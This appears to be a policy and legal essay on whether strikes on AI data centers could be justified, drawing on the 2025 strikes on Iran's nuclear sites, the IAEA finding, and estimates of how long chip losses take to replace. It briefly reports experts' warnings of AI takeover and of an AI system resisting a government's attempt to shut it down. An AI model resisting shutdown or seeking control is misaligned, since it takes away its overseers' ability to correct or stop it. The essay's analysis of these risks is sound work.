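### The finding of 12 June 2025

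Israel was in a better position when it attacked Iran in June 2025, because the IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance the day before. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The inspectors had supplied the facts, but the governments on the Board made the finding.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is mostly about cooperation. The Board found that since 2019 Iran had repeatedly failed to account for undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. The agency had concluded that these locations belonged to a secret program Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Board also said that inspectors could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

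#### How governments used it

Israel cited the finding in its official justification, a letter from its foreign minister that its UN ambassador, Danon, circulated (*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2025). An article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also listed it among the signs that Iran's weapons program had "crossed the proverbial Rubicon".

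European governments were more careful. At the UN Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025), held on the day the strikes began, France's ambassador reaffirmed Israel's right to protect itself and later mentioned the inspectors' finding, but did not call the strikes lawful. Three days later, the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany, the United Kingdom* (2025) cited both that right and Iran's "ongoing non-compliance". After the American strikes, according to SIPRI, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that they had no legal framework but saw "a legitimacy in neutralizing Iran's nuclear structures".

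Other governments thought the finding had helped cause the attack. Russia's ambassador told the Council that Western pressure at the IAEA had encouraged Israel. Tehran made a similar complaint about the agency's report on Iran's program, according to *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Speaking for Britain, France and Germany, Britain's ambassador to the agency, Corinne Kitsell, rejected such claims and called attempts to link the crisis to the Board's resolution "manipulative" (*Situation in the Middle East*, Kitsell, 2025).

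Panama took a middle position. Its ambassador noted the inspectors' finding but said that nobody yet knew the practical extent of Iran's breaches, and that neither side should let the breaches lead to a wider war.

#### What it did not authorize

Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board can report a non-compliant state to the Security Council and cut off its technical assistance, and the General Conference can suspend its membership rights. Neither body can authorize force. The United States did not claim otherwise. According to an Iranian reply that the IAEA published, the US representative told the Board that nothing in the Statute prevents states from defending themselves. Iran answered that the Statute was not a pretext for aggression. Verfassungsblog's *U.S. Attacks on Iran* (2025) argues that self-defense is lawful only in response to an armed attack, and that states should resolve nuclear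 concerns through treaties and negotiation.

The finding also did not support the most important part of Israel's case, the claim in its letter that "reliable intelligence" showed Iran speeding up secret work on a weapon. *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) recounts US intelligence reports from early 2025 that Iran could make weapon-usable uranium within days. The same reports put Iran at least a year from fitting a warhead to a ballistic missile and concluded that it had not decided to build a nuclear weapon.

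So even with inspectors in the country, the claim that time had run out came from the attacker. The finding made that claim easier to believe because it showed that Iran had hidden things before.

### The steps before force

The Board had found Iran in non-compliance once before, in September 2005, and reported it to the Security Council early the next year. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief. The agreement took ten years to reach, and the United States abandoned it in 2018, but for a time it restrained Iran without an open attack.

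In 2025 the Board took only the first step. It asked Iran for explanations and access, supported Iran's talks with the United States, and left open when it would report Iran to the Council. Kitsell said the resolution had given Iran "a final opportunity". Israel began bombing Iran less than a day later, two days before the next round of talks.

Pakistan's ambassador said the attack was all the more repugnant because it came during negotiations. Kuwait, speaking for the Gulf monarchies, condemned the attack and warned that it could obstruct the talks. In June 2026 the Board still said it was ready to decide the timing of a report. By the time the Board referred Iran to the Council that September, Iran had been through two wars.

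### How inspections protect a site

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council on the first day of the 2025 strikes that states must not attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. His agency's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before, so he evidently did not think a breach removed the protection. An attacker could disagree, because the IAEA resolutions he quoted in *Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* cover only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", and the agency could not confirm that Iran's program was peaceful.

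Governments also have a practical reason to protect inspected sites, because a country that expects bombs may stop letting inspectors in. SIPRI reports that after Israel's first strikes, Iran broke the IAEA's seals and moved its containers of enriched uranium. A year later the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to the material.

But this protection has often failed. Castelli recalls that neither the UN nor the IAEA directly condemned Iraq's bombing of Bushehr in the 1980s. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, refused to call a special Board meeting, partly because the unfinished reactor held no nuclear fuel. In September 2025 Iran drafted an IAEA resolution condemning the strikes on its sites, then withdrew it. Western diplomats said the United States had threatened to cut its funding for the agency.

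The reaction also depends heavily on who attacks. The European Union quickly condemned Russia for attacking Ukraine's nuclear power plants in 2022, but SIPRI described EU leaders' response to the strikes on Iran as muted.

### The same argument without a treaty

A state that bombed an AI data center could not accuse the host state of violating a treaty limit on AI training, because none exists. It could still allege that the host state had failed to prevent serious harm to other countries, but it is uncertain how that duty applies to AI. A treaty would give governments something definite to check, such as whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size.

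The striking state also could not cite evidence from a neutral source. Its evidence might be an intercepted message or a source inside the company, and it would have to choose between publishing that evidence and asking to be trusted. The United States faced the same choice after it bombed the El-Shifa factory in Sudan in 1998, and its evidence is still disputed.

There is also no established process for getting from suspicion to sanctions. The striking state could take its fears to the Security Council, which can deal with any threat to peace. But no agency would check its claims or set the suspected state a deadline.

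The host state would also have fewer protections to invoke than if a nuclear facility were struck. A data center has the ordinary protection of the UN Charter's ban on force and, in wartime, of the rule against attacking civilian objects. But it is not covered by anything like the IAEA's resolutions on attacks against nuclear facilities, or by the extra protection that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives to nuclear power stations, even some that are military objectives, because of the radiation they could release.

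Governments could not say, as the Council did in 1981, that the strike had damaged an inspection system. But they might say it had made one harder to create, because companies and governments would hide their data centers instead of opening them to inspectors.

#### Would this make a strike harder to excuse?

The reactions to Israel's strikes in 1981 and 2025 suggest that an inspectors' finding would affect how a strike is received. Every member of the UN Security Council condemned the 1981 attack on Iraq, which had a clean record, while several Western governments spoke sympathetically about the 2025 attack on Iran, which had an adverse finding against it.

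Much else was different in 2025, though. Iran had fired missiles at Israel the year before and had supplied weapons to groups that attacked it, and European governments had spent years trying to limit its nuclear program. The inspectors' finding was also not enough on its own. It still stood in February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, but Just Security reported a growing consensus among international lawyers that this operation went beyond self-defense.

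The opposite argument is that nobody can blame a frightened state for skipping a procedure that doesn't exist. A state that believes a rival is months from superintelligence has no inspectors to call, so it must act on its own intelligence reports or do nothing.

Threats of sabotage may not get inspectors in, either. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that such threats will push rivals to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would get them only if the threat had already worked.

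This explains why a leader might feel driven to strike, but it gives other governments no reason to approve. A state that was sincerely afraid would make the same claim as one that wanted to cripple a competitor, and outsiders could not tell the two apart. The lack of a treaty therefore makes a strike more tempting but also harder to justify.

The lack of inspections would also make it harder for the attacked country to prove its innocence. Iraq could point to the inspectors' reports, but a government hosting an AI company could offer only its own word and the company's. Without independent findings, most governments would probably believe whichever side they already trusted.

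### What exists in late 2026

Several governments now regulate the most advanced AI, but their laws bind companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

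The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the publication Transformer reported in December. This is the closest thing to resident inspectors, but the evaluators would report to Washington, so China could not treat them as neutral.

A company that broke one of these laws would answer to the government that made it. China could not claim that a breach of California law had violated China's rights. But China could cite a published incident report or audit, which would be better evidence than it has now.

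On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said his government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could matter most after a strike, if the inspectors came from outside the country they were checking and could publish what they found. With principles alone, a state could accuse a rival of bad faith, but there would be no inspection to establish whether the accusation was true.

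#### A treaty with inspectors

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper by two MIRI researchers, proposes much more. It calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would monitor and limit computing power, and could eventually halt work on the most advanced models until they were confident that it was safe to resume. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low in this scenario and high in one where countries restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage.

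Such a treaty would serve all four functions of the NPT and its safeguards. It would require members to limit training, and monitors would gather evidence of whether they complied. A state that exceeded the limit would have to answer to the other members, while one that had passed its inspections would be in Iraq's position in 1981. The treaty would therefore make strikes on compliant states harder to excuse and strikes on violators easier to excuse.

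Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they could count chips, but it is harder to tell what the chips are computing. Barnett and Scher list the monitoring of known data centers among their open research questions. They also warn that large AI projects, which are visible today because training takes thousands of advanced chips, may not always need so many.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a draft treaty online to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would let members use force as a last resort to destroy AI hardware, even in countries that had not joined.

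### Whether a treaty would bind a state outside it

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. If nearly all states obeyed a limit on AI training because they considered it law, the limit could in time become customary law and bind newcomers too. States that had objected from the start could still claim an exemption, and breaking a customary rule, like breaking a treaty, is not in itself an armed attack.

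A treaty also cannot give its members a right to bomb an outsider. The UN Charter prevails over other agreements, and lawyers generally hold that states cannot contract out of its ban on aggression. The draft's appeal to self-defense would face the same objection as a strike without a treaty, that training a model is not an armed attack.

Members of an AI treaty could perhaps consent in advance to the use of force against them. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organization intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can give such consent years ahead, especially if it objects when the intervention happens. Even if that consent were invalid, a member that had accepted inspections and penalties would get less sympathy after a strike than a state that had promised nothing.

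Only the Security Council could reliably bind a state that stayed out of an AI treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Within a week the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and follow the treaty's rules, and imposed sanctions, but did not authorize force. The Council could do the same to a country that defied an AI treaty, or go further and approve a strike. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so either could block action against itself.

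## Stigma and ordinary commercial use

Governments can treat a technology as shameful even when no treaty limits it, and that stigma may affect how much sympathy a bombed country gets. Because nuclear weapons have a worse reputation than commercial AI, a strike on a data center could look worse than a strike on a reactor.

The sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". Sauer and Reveraert (2018) apply his idea to nuclear weapons in *The potential stigmatizing effect*. They stress that a stigma depends on what other people think of the attribute, not on the attribute itself.

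Stigma is different from illegality. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster bombs, so American companies may lawfully make them. Textron, the last American maker, still stopped making them in 2016, partly because political opposition had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

Stigma also differs from fear, because people can admire a thing that frightens them. Charles de Gaulle wanted an atomic bomb partly so that France would still count as a great power. Boris Johnson wrote in 2015, as mayor of London, that scrapping Britain's nuclear missiles would signal that the country no longer wished to be taken seriously.

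### The nuclear taboo and the states marked as proliferators

Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) is the best-known account of how using nuclear weapons became shameful. It defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, based on the belief that such use is wrong and not just on the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The taboo did not come from law, since the nuclear powers have always defended the legality of some uses.

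In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought small nuclear weapons would inevitably gain "conventional" status. Tannenwald credits the taboo that developed instead largely to antinuclear movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which pressed for it against long American resistance.

The taboo covers using nuclear weapons, but having them still brings prestige, at least to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers. Sauer and Reveraert argue that the NPT came to stigmatize states that break it or stay outside it, such as North Korea.

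Which states get that label depends heavily on power. Rabinowitz (2020), reviewing Michal Smetana's book *Nuclear Deviance*, compares three of them:

- Iran denied wanting a bomb and won back some respectability with the 2015 agreement, which implicitly accepted its uranium enrichment.
- North Korea largely failed to improve its image.
- India tested weapons in 1998 without ever joining the NPT, and governments around the world condemned it. It later became a respectable nuclear power because the United States wanted a partnership and got the rules on nuclear exports changed.

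South Korea and Egypt had also broken NPT commitments, but other governments never treated them as rogues.

### The argument, tested on al-Kibar

The argument that a strike on commercial AI would be received worse has three premises:

1. The bombed nuclear sites were connected to a weapon that most governments shun.
2. That connection is part of the reason the attackers got off lightly.
3. Commercial AI has no such connection.

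If all three are true, sympathy should go to the owner and host state of a bombed data center. Israel's 2007 raid on the reactor at al-Kibar in Syria seems to support the first two, because the reactor was secret, North Korea had reportedly helped build it, and hardly anyone protested. Daryl Kimball, then head of the Arms Control Association, read the silence as a degree of acceptance, according to Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike*.

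The timing weakens that reading, because the silence began before most governments could have known what Israel had bombed. Eight weeks after the raid, Weitz (2007) reported in *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* that even the basic facts were still in dispute. Some Israeli analysts doubted that the target was nuclear, and a Syrian spokesman said the Israelis "didn't even kill a goat". Press reports mentioned North Korea, so suspicion may have reduced support for Syria somewhat, but no government had a confirmed reactor to disapprove of until April 2008.

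Several other explanations fit the silence at least as well:

- **Syria's isolation.** Weitz thought that Syria's interference in Lebanon and its ties to Iran had alienated the Sunni Arab governments, which might otherwise have protested.
- **Syria's secrecy.** An opinion piece in The Forward suggested that Syria kept away from the Security Council because it did not want foreigners examining the site.
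- **Other negotiations.** China, Japan, Russia and South Korea were in delicate talks with North Korea about its own nuclear program and did not want to endanger them.
- **Israel's silence.** Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) adds a legal point to this, that states need not answer a claim nobody has made.

Israel's admission in March 2018 removed some of these reasons for silence, but Arab governments still said nothing. A senior Egyptian official told Israel Hayom that any statement would harm Arab leaders' interests. By then Syria was in a civil war, and the Islamic State had held the area around the site for a time. In *The Al-Kibar Strike*, Chachko (2018) considers both the political explanation and the possibility that Syria's rule-breaking reduced sympathy for it.

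Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a bigger problem for the second premise. Inspectors had vouched for the reactor and the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, but Israel's penalties were still small. Stigma may help to explain why governments condemned this raid and ignored the other, but it can't explain why Israel faced only small penalties for both, which American protection explains better.

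### Uranium and computing power

The third premise depends on what else the technology is for. Uranium enrichment and computing power are both dual-use, but in very different proportions.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. These levels are the same for every country, so inspectors can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of that material is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Nearly all the work of reaching 90 percent was already done, and Iran had no convincing civilian use for the material.

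Enrichment plants also have few customers. A handful of companies supply almost all of the world's roughly 440 power reactors. Iran's only working nuclear power station, Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel rather than fuel from the enrichment plant at Natanz. The bombing of Natanz therefore caused no power cuts.

Computing power has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have never thought about where the machines are. There is also no agreed amount of computing that counts as dangerous. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, while California's law on frontier AI starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds determine which companies have to follow the rules, but they are poor measures of danger because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

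*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology rather than with electricity or the printing press, but also says that AI "spans virtually every sector, including finance, healthcare, and defense". The comparison works for what AI might do, but less well for how people feel about it, since few people have a use for nerve gas and many now use AI at work.

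Mixed use also helps the attacker justify a strike. If chips that serve a hospital today could train a dangerous model next month, the attacker can call any large data center a threat and say that its innocent customers were there as cover. But the same charge applies to hundreds of sites, probably including the attacker's own.

A site used only for training would lose some of the protection that ordinary customers provide. The polling firm Public First asked Americans about data centers for different purposes, and ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* gives some of the results. (ITIF is a Washington think tank that generally favors the technology industry.)

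| Group | Data centers for online banking | Data centers for training AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely Democratic voters | 41% support, 27% oppose | 29% support, 41% oppose |
| Republican voters | 54% support, 19% oppose | 46% support, 24% oppose |
| Youngest adults | 41% support, 25% oppose | 31% support, 38% oppose |

### Fear without much stigma

Americans are worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent hold this view, including 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats.

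But few people want to abolish the technology. Only 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes a poll from the same month in similar terms. People also tend to blame the user. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

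Fear of AI can increase demand for it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support these uses, contrary to what the researchers expected. Wanting a dangerous weapon is a natural response when a rival might have one, and it is very different from seeing the weapon as shameful.

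Data centers may be closer to being stigmatized than AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, 12 points more than in the spring, although their views of AI in general had hardly changed. Caltech researchers counted more than 50 US counties with bans, nearly all temporary, and at least 88 canceled projects since 2021. A poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data center, which suggests that many were objecting to AI or to the companies.

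Americans' opposition to data centers is weak evidence that they would accept a strike on one. People who dislike a company, or want their county to refuse it a building permit, may still be furious if another country bombs it. American opinion is also unusual. In a 15-country poll for the *Financial Times*, reported by BizPac Review, 26 percent of American voters supported building more AI data centers, compared with 65 percent in India and 74 percent in Nigeria. Governments whose voters want data centers would have more reason to protest a strike on one.

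### How a stigma could form

Tannenwald's history suggests that AI's reputation could change. Campaigners and weaker states did much to establish the nuclear taboo, and there are already campaigns against advanced AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right.

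The statement's demand is narrower than its headline suggests. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast. A stigma usually needs a simpler rule, like the one behind the nuclear taboo, which works because everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off. There is no equally obvious test for whether a training run has produced superintelligence.

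Warnings from inside the field have become more urgent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human ratings, told a Toronto audience in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. Days later, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

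Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, a view he admits few people in the industry share. Yet he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and has not called the work disgraceful, which shows how far AI is from being a shunned technology.

A serious accident might do more than lectures to create a stigma, but even after Hiroshima, American officials treated nuclear weapons as ordinary for years. Protest against nuclear testing grew in the 1950s, helped by evidence that the public could understand. Sauer and Reveraert mention the radioactive strontium that scientists found in babies' teeth, which strengthened the campaign for the 1963 treaty banning most tests.

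An AI disaster might leave no clear evidence that AI caused it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that an ordinary person might not know whether AI had caused a crisis or whether governments or companies were abusing AI. He was thinking of a government trying to shut down an AI system that was resisting control. A foreign government that bombed data centers to shut down such a system would be even easier to blame.

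### Governments that want the technology themselves

The main reason to doubt that an AI stigma will form is that the governments that would have to impose it are competing to build AI, so condemning a rival's training run would oblige them to justify their own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, even though some AI companies' leaders have called for one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts chemical weapons, which carry a powerful taboo, with AI, where being ahead brings prestige and restraint looks like weakness.

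Hypocrisy does not always prevent a country from stigmatizing others, as the nuclear case shows. The United States kept thousands of warheads while persuading much of the world that Iran and North Korea were rogues. It could do this because the NPT had divided countries into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not. AI has no such treaty. Washington or Beijing could still try to separate responsible developers from reckless ones, but each would probably count its own companies as responsible, and many other governments would accept neither list.

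To stigmatize a country, a label must also harm it. In a study summarized by the Peace Research Center Prague, Müberra Dinler argues that Iran's leaders have turned foreign condemnation into a source of pride at home. Such pride does not help a country much after a strike, when it needs sympathy from outsiders.

In the near term, the host country's reputation will probably affect sympathy more than AI's reputation. Governments would more readily believe that a data center served banks and hospitals if it were in the Netherlands than if it were in North Korea. If an attacker bombed the North Korean one, many governments might say as little as they did about the strike on al-Kibar.

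## Necessity and last resort when a strike can only delay

A host state with a bad reputation may get less sympathy, but its reputation does not make bombing it necessary. A state that claims self-defense must show that it needed force to stop an armed attack. A preventive strike on a data center would have to meet that requirement, even though it might delay an AI project by only a few months.

Necessity means that nothing short of force would have stopped the attack. Last resort is the part of necessity that requires a state to have tried peaceful alternatives or to have good reason to think them useless. Imminence concerns how close in time an attack must be before a state may act against it.

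### What Webster and the judges required

Lawyers usually trace these rules to the *Caroline* affair and quote Daniel Webster's phrase about a need that left no time to deliberate. In the same 1841 letter, Webster wrote that Britain also had to show that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy, accepted the test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it.

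The Caroline case supports anticipatory self-defense less strongly than its fame suggests. The rebels had already been firing at the Canadian shore from an island in the Niagara River, so Britain was interrupting an attack in progress.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice left open whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question. It did rule that the main US operations against Nicaragua were not necessary to remove the danger to El Salvador. They began months after El Salvador's army beat back a rebel offensive in January 1981, and by then the greatest danger had passed.

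The Oil Platforms case is a closer parallel to a strike on a data center. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018), in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, note that Iran ran the platforms commercially. The United States said Iran was using them to help attack ships. The Court was not persuaded that bombing them was necessary, partly because the United States had complained to Iran many times about mines and attacks on shipping but never about the platforms. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The Court called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", with no room for the attacker's discretion.

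A government that bombed a data center without ever complaining about it to the host state would have the same problem. Its lawyers might answer that the *Oil Platforms* judgment is a weak authority. The article *The Oil Platforms Case* concludes that the Court handled the law of self-defense inadequately and should not have dealt with the case as it did.

### The last window of opportunity

Some lawyers think an attack can count as imminent even if it is some way off, provided that waiting would lose the state its last good chance to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts accepted a version of this view. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at Britain's Foreign Office, published a list of factors for judging imminence, including whether there will be other opportunities to act effectively. The British and Australian governments endorsed the list in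 2017.

These versions still have limits. The *Tallinn Manual* experts also required that the attacker be clearly committed to launching an armed attack. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, told Parliament in 2004 that a state may use force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat.

Without such a limit, the idea would permit almost any preventive war, because a state loses some chance to act whenever a rival grows stronger. The Security Council rejected such an argument from Israel after the Osirak raid. After the invasion of Iraq revived the debate, the UN's 2004 panel said it did not favor "the rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51". Leopold von Carlowitz, a German researcher who had been a lawyer for Iran in the Oil Platforms case, cites that sentence to argue against the wider reading.

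An attacker may well be right to say that its last chance to stop an AI model comes just before training ends, but a company finishing a training run has not committed anyone to an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) themselves call the sabotage they expect "preventive".

The rules are looser after an attack. According to a legal argument in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, a state defending itself may keep using force until it has removed the enemy's capability to continue the attack, with no fixed time limit. This generous reading still applies only if an attack has already happened.

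### Whether force that only buys time can be necessary

A strike that only postpones a danger can still be necessary, because most defense is temporary. The rebels could have hired another steamer after the *Caroline* burned, and an army that blows up a bridge gains only the days its enemy needs to find another crossing. Those days can save a city's people if the defenders use them to evacuate.

*The Limits of Self-Defense*, a philosophical essay, gives a more useful test. It argues that the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off among the harm it causes, its chance of success and how completely it protects. A partial defense can pass this test, but it justifies less harm than a complete one.

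In 2004, a UN panel proposed similar criteria for the Security Council. Before authorizing force, the Council should consider whether the action has a reasonable chance of meeting the threat and whether its consequences would probably be worse than those of doing nothing. These criteria do not bind a state acting in self-defense, but other governments would probably judge a strike in much the same way. They would want to know how much time the attacker expected to gain and how it planned to use it.

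### What the nuclear strikes delayed

Israel's government said in 1981 that the Osirak reactor would have given Iraq a bomb by the middle of the decade. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Israel's raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons program.

Estimates for the June 2025 strikes on Iran differed widely within weeks:

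| Source | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment leaked to the press | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| CIA director | Years to rebuild key facilities |

The officials were partly measuring different things. Restarting some centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding the plants that turn enriched uranium into a weapon. Any estimate also depends on how hard the target tries to rebuild, and inspectors could no longer see what Iran was doing.

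The second war began eight months later, so nobody will ever know which figure was right. President Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the sites. A government that says this and then goes back to war partly over the same program will find it hard to persuade others that its next strike would end it.

### What a strike on a data center leaves behind

Bombs can destroy the building, its power and cooling equipment, and the chips. The company would normally keep its staff, methods and other sites. It would probably also keep copies of its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run.

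Bombing a data center halfway through a training run might not force the developer to start over. Developers save their progress regularly, and the MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* points out that they can return to the last good version after sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a company can move its training to another facility, and that methods for spreading one run over several sites could make each building less important.

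Iran's enriched uranium is the nearest nuclear equivalent to saved weights. It took years to produce, and the IAEA lost track of it after the strikes. Weights are much easier to preserve because a company can keep copies in several countries, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone.

### How long the chips take to replace

Chips are the hardest part of a large data center to replace, so it is worth estimating how long a country would need to recover them. Suppose that its stock of computing power doubles every *D* months and that a strike destroys a fraction *f* of it. If deliveries continue as before, then after *t* months the country has added 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> − 1 times its old stock. It is back to its old level when this addition equals *f*, which gives:

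*t* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*)

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, which gives a value for *D*. That figure covers chips sold each quarter, but if sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. In November, Epoch separately estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, which implies a doubling time of just under nine months.

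With *D* = 9, a country that lost 10 percent of its chips would recover in about 1.2 months. A country that lost half would need 5.3 months. One that lost all of them would need nine, because the next nine months of deliveries would equal all the chips it had ever installed.

This delay applies to a project that was about to have enough computing power when the strike happened. If the project still needed *M* times the country's present stock, the delay shrinks to *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*/*M*), because the destroyed chips would have been a smaller share of what it needed.

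| Share of chips destroyed | Project needs today's stock | Project needs twice that | Project needs four times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 100% | 9 months | 5.3 months | 2.9 months |

An early strike therefore gains very little time, and it would come when the two sides still had plenty of time to talk. A late strike gains more time, but the attacker has to know that it is late.

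Even 10 percent of the world's AI computing power is a lot to destroy. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold about 44 percent of that power, so an average site holds about half a percent. The largest sites hold more, but one strike on one building would barely show up in the table.

#### Where the estimate could be wrong

Several assumptions make the estimated delay too short. New chips need buildings and electricity, and after the 2026 attacks on data centers some repairs looked likely to take months or years. The formula also assumes the strike does not disrupt chip factories, most of which are in Taiwan, and that buyers and insurers are still willing to pay for new data centers. Growth may also be slowing. According to Epoch AI, yearly growth in new capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, every figure in the table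 would double.

Other assumptions overstate the delay. The leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains, so their governments could find replacement chips at home. If the leading project used a fifth of a country's chips and a strike destroyed that fifth, the government could replace them by taking over a quarter of the surviving chips. Cloud customers would lose computing power, but the project might lose only the weeks it took to move.

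#### A country that cannot buy more chips

The nine-month figure is worldwide, so it fits a country that can buy chips freely, which China cannot. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

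Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, lacks the fast memory its chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

If a country built up its chip stock from imports it can no longer get, and its own factories add a fifth of that stock each year, it would need two and a half years to recover from losing half of its chips, compared with 5.3 months for a country that could still buy on the world market. Russia is in a similar position after losing Yandex's supercomputers.

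An American strike on China could therefore cause a longer delay than a Chinese strike on the United States. But a country short of chips is also less likely to be close to superintelligence, so there would be less reason to attack it.

### The best case for a few months

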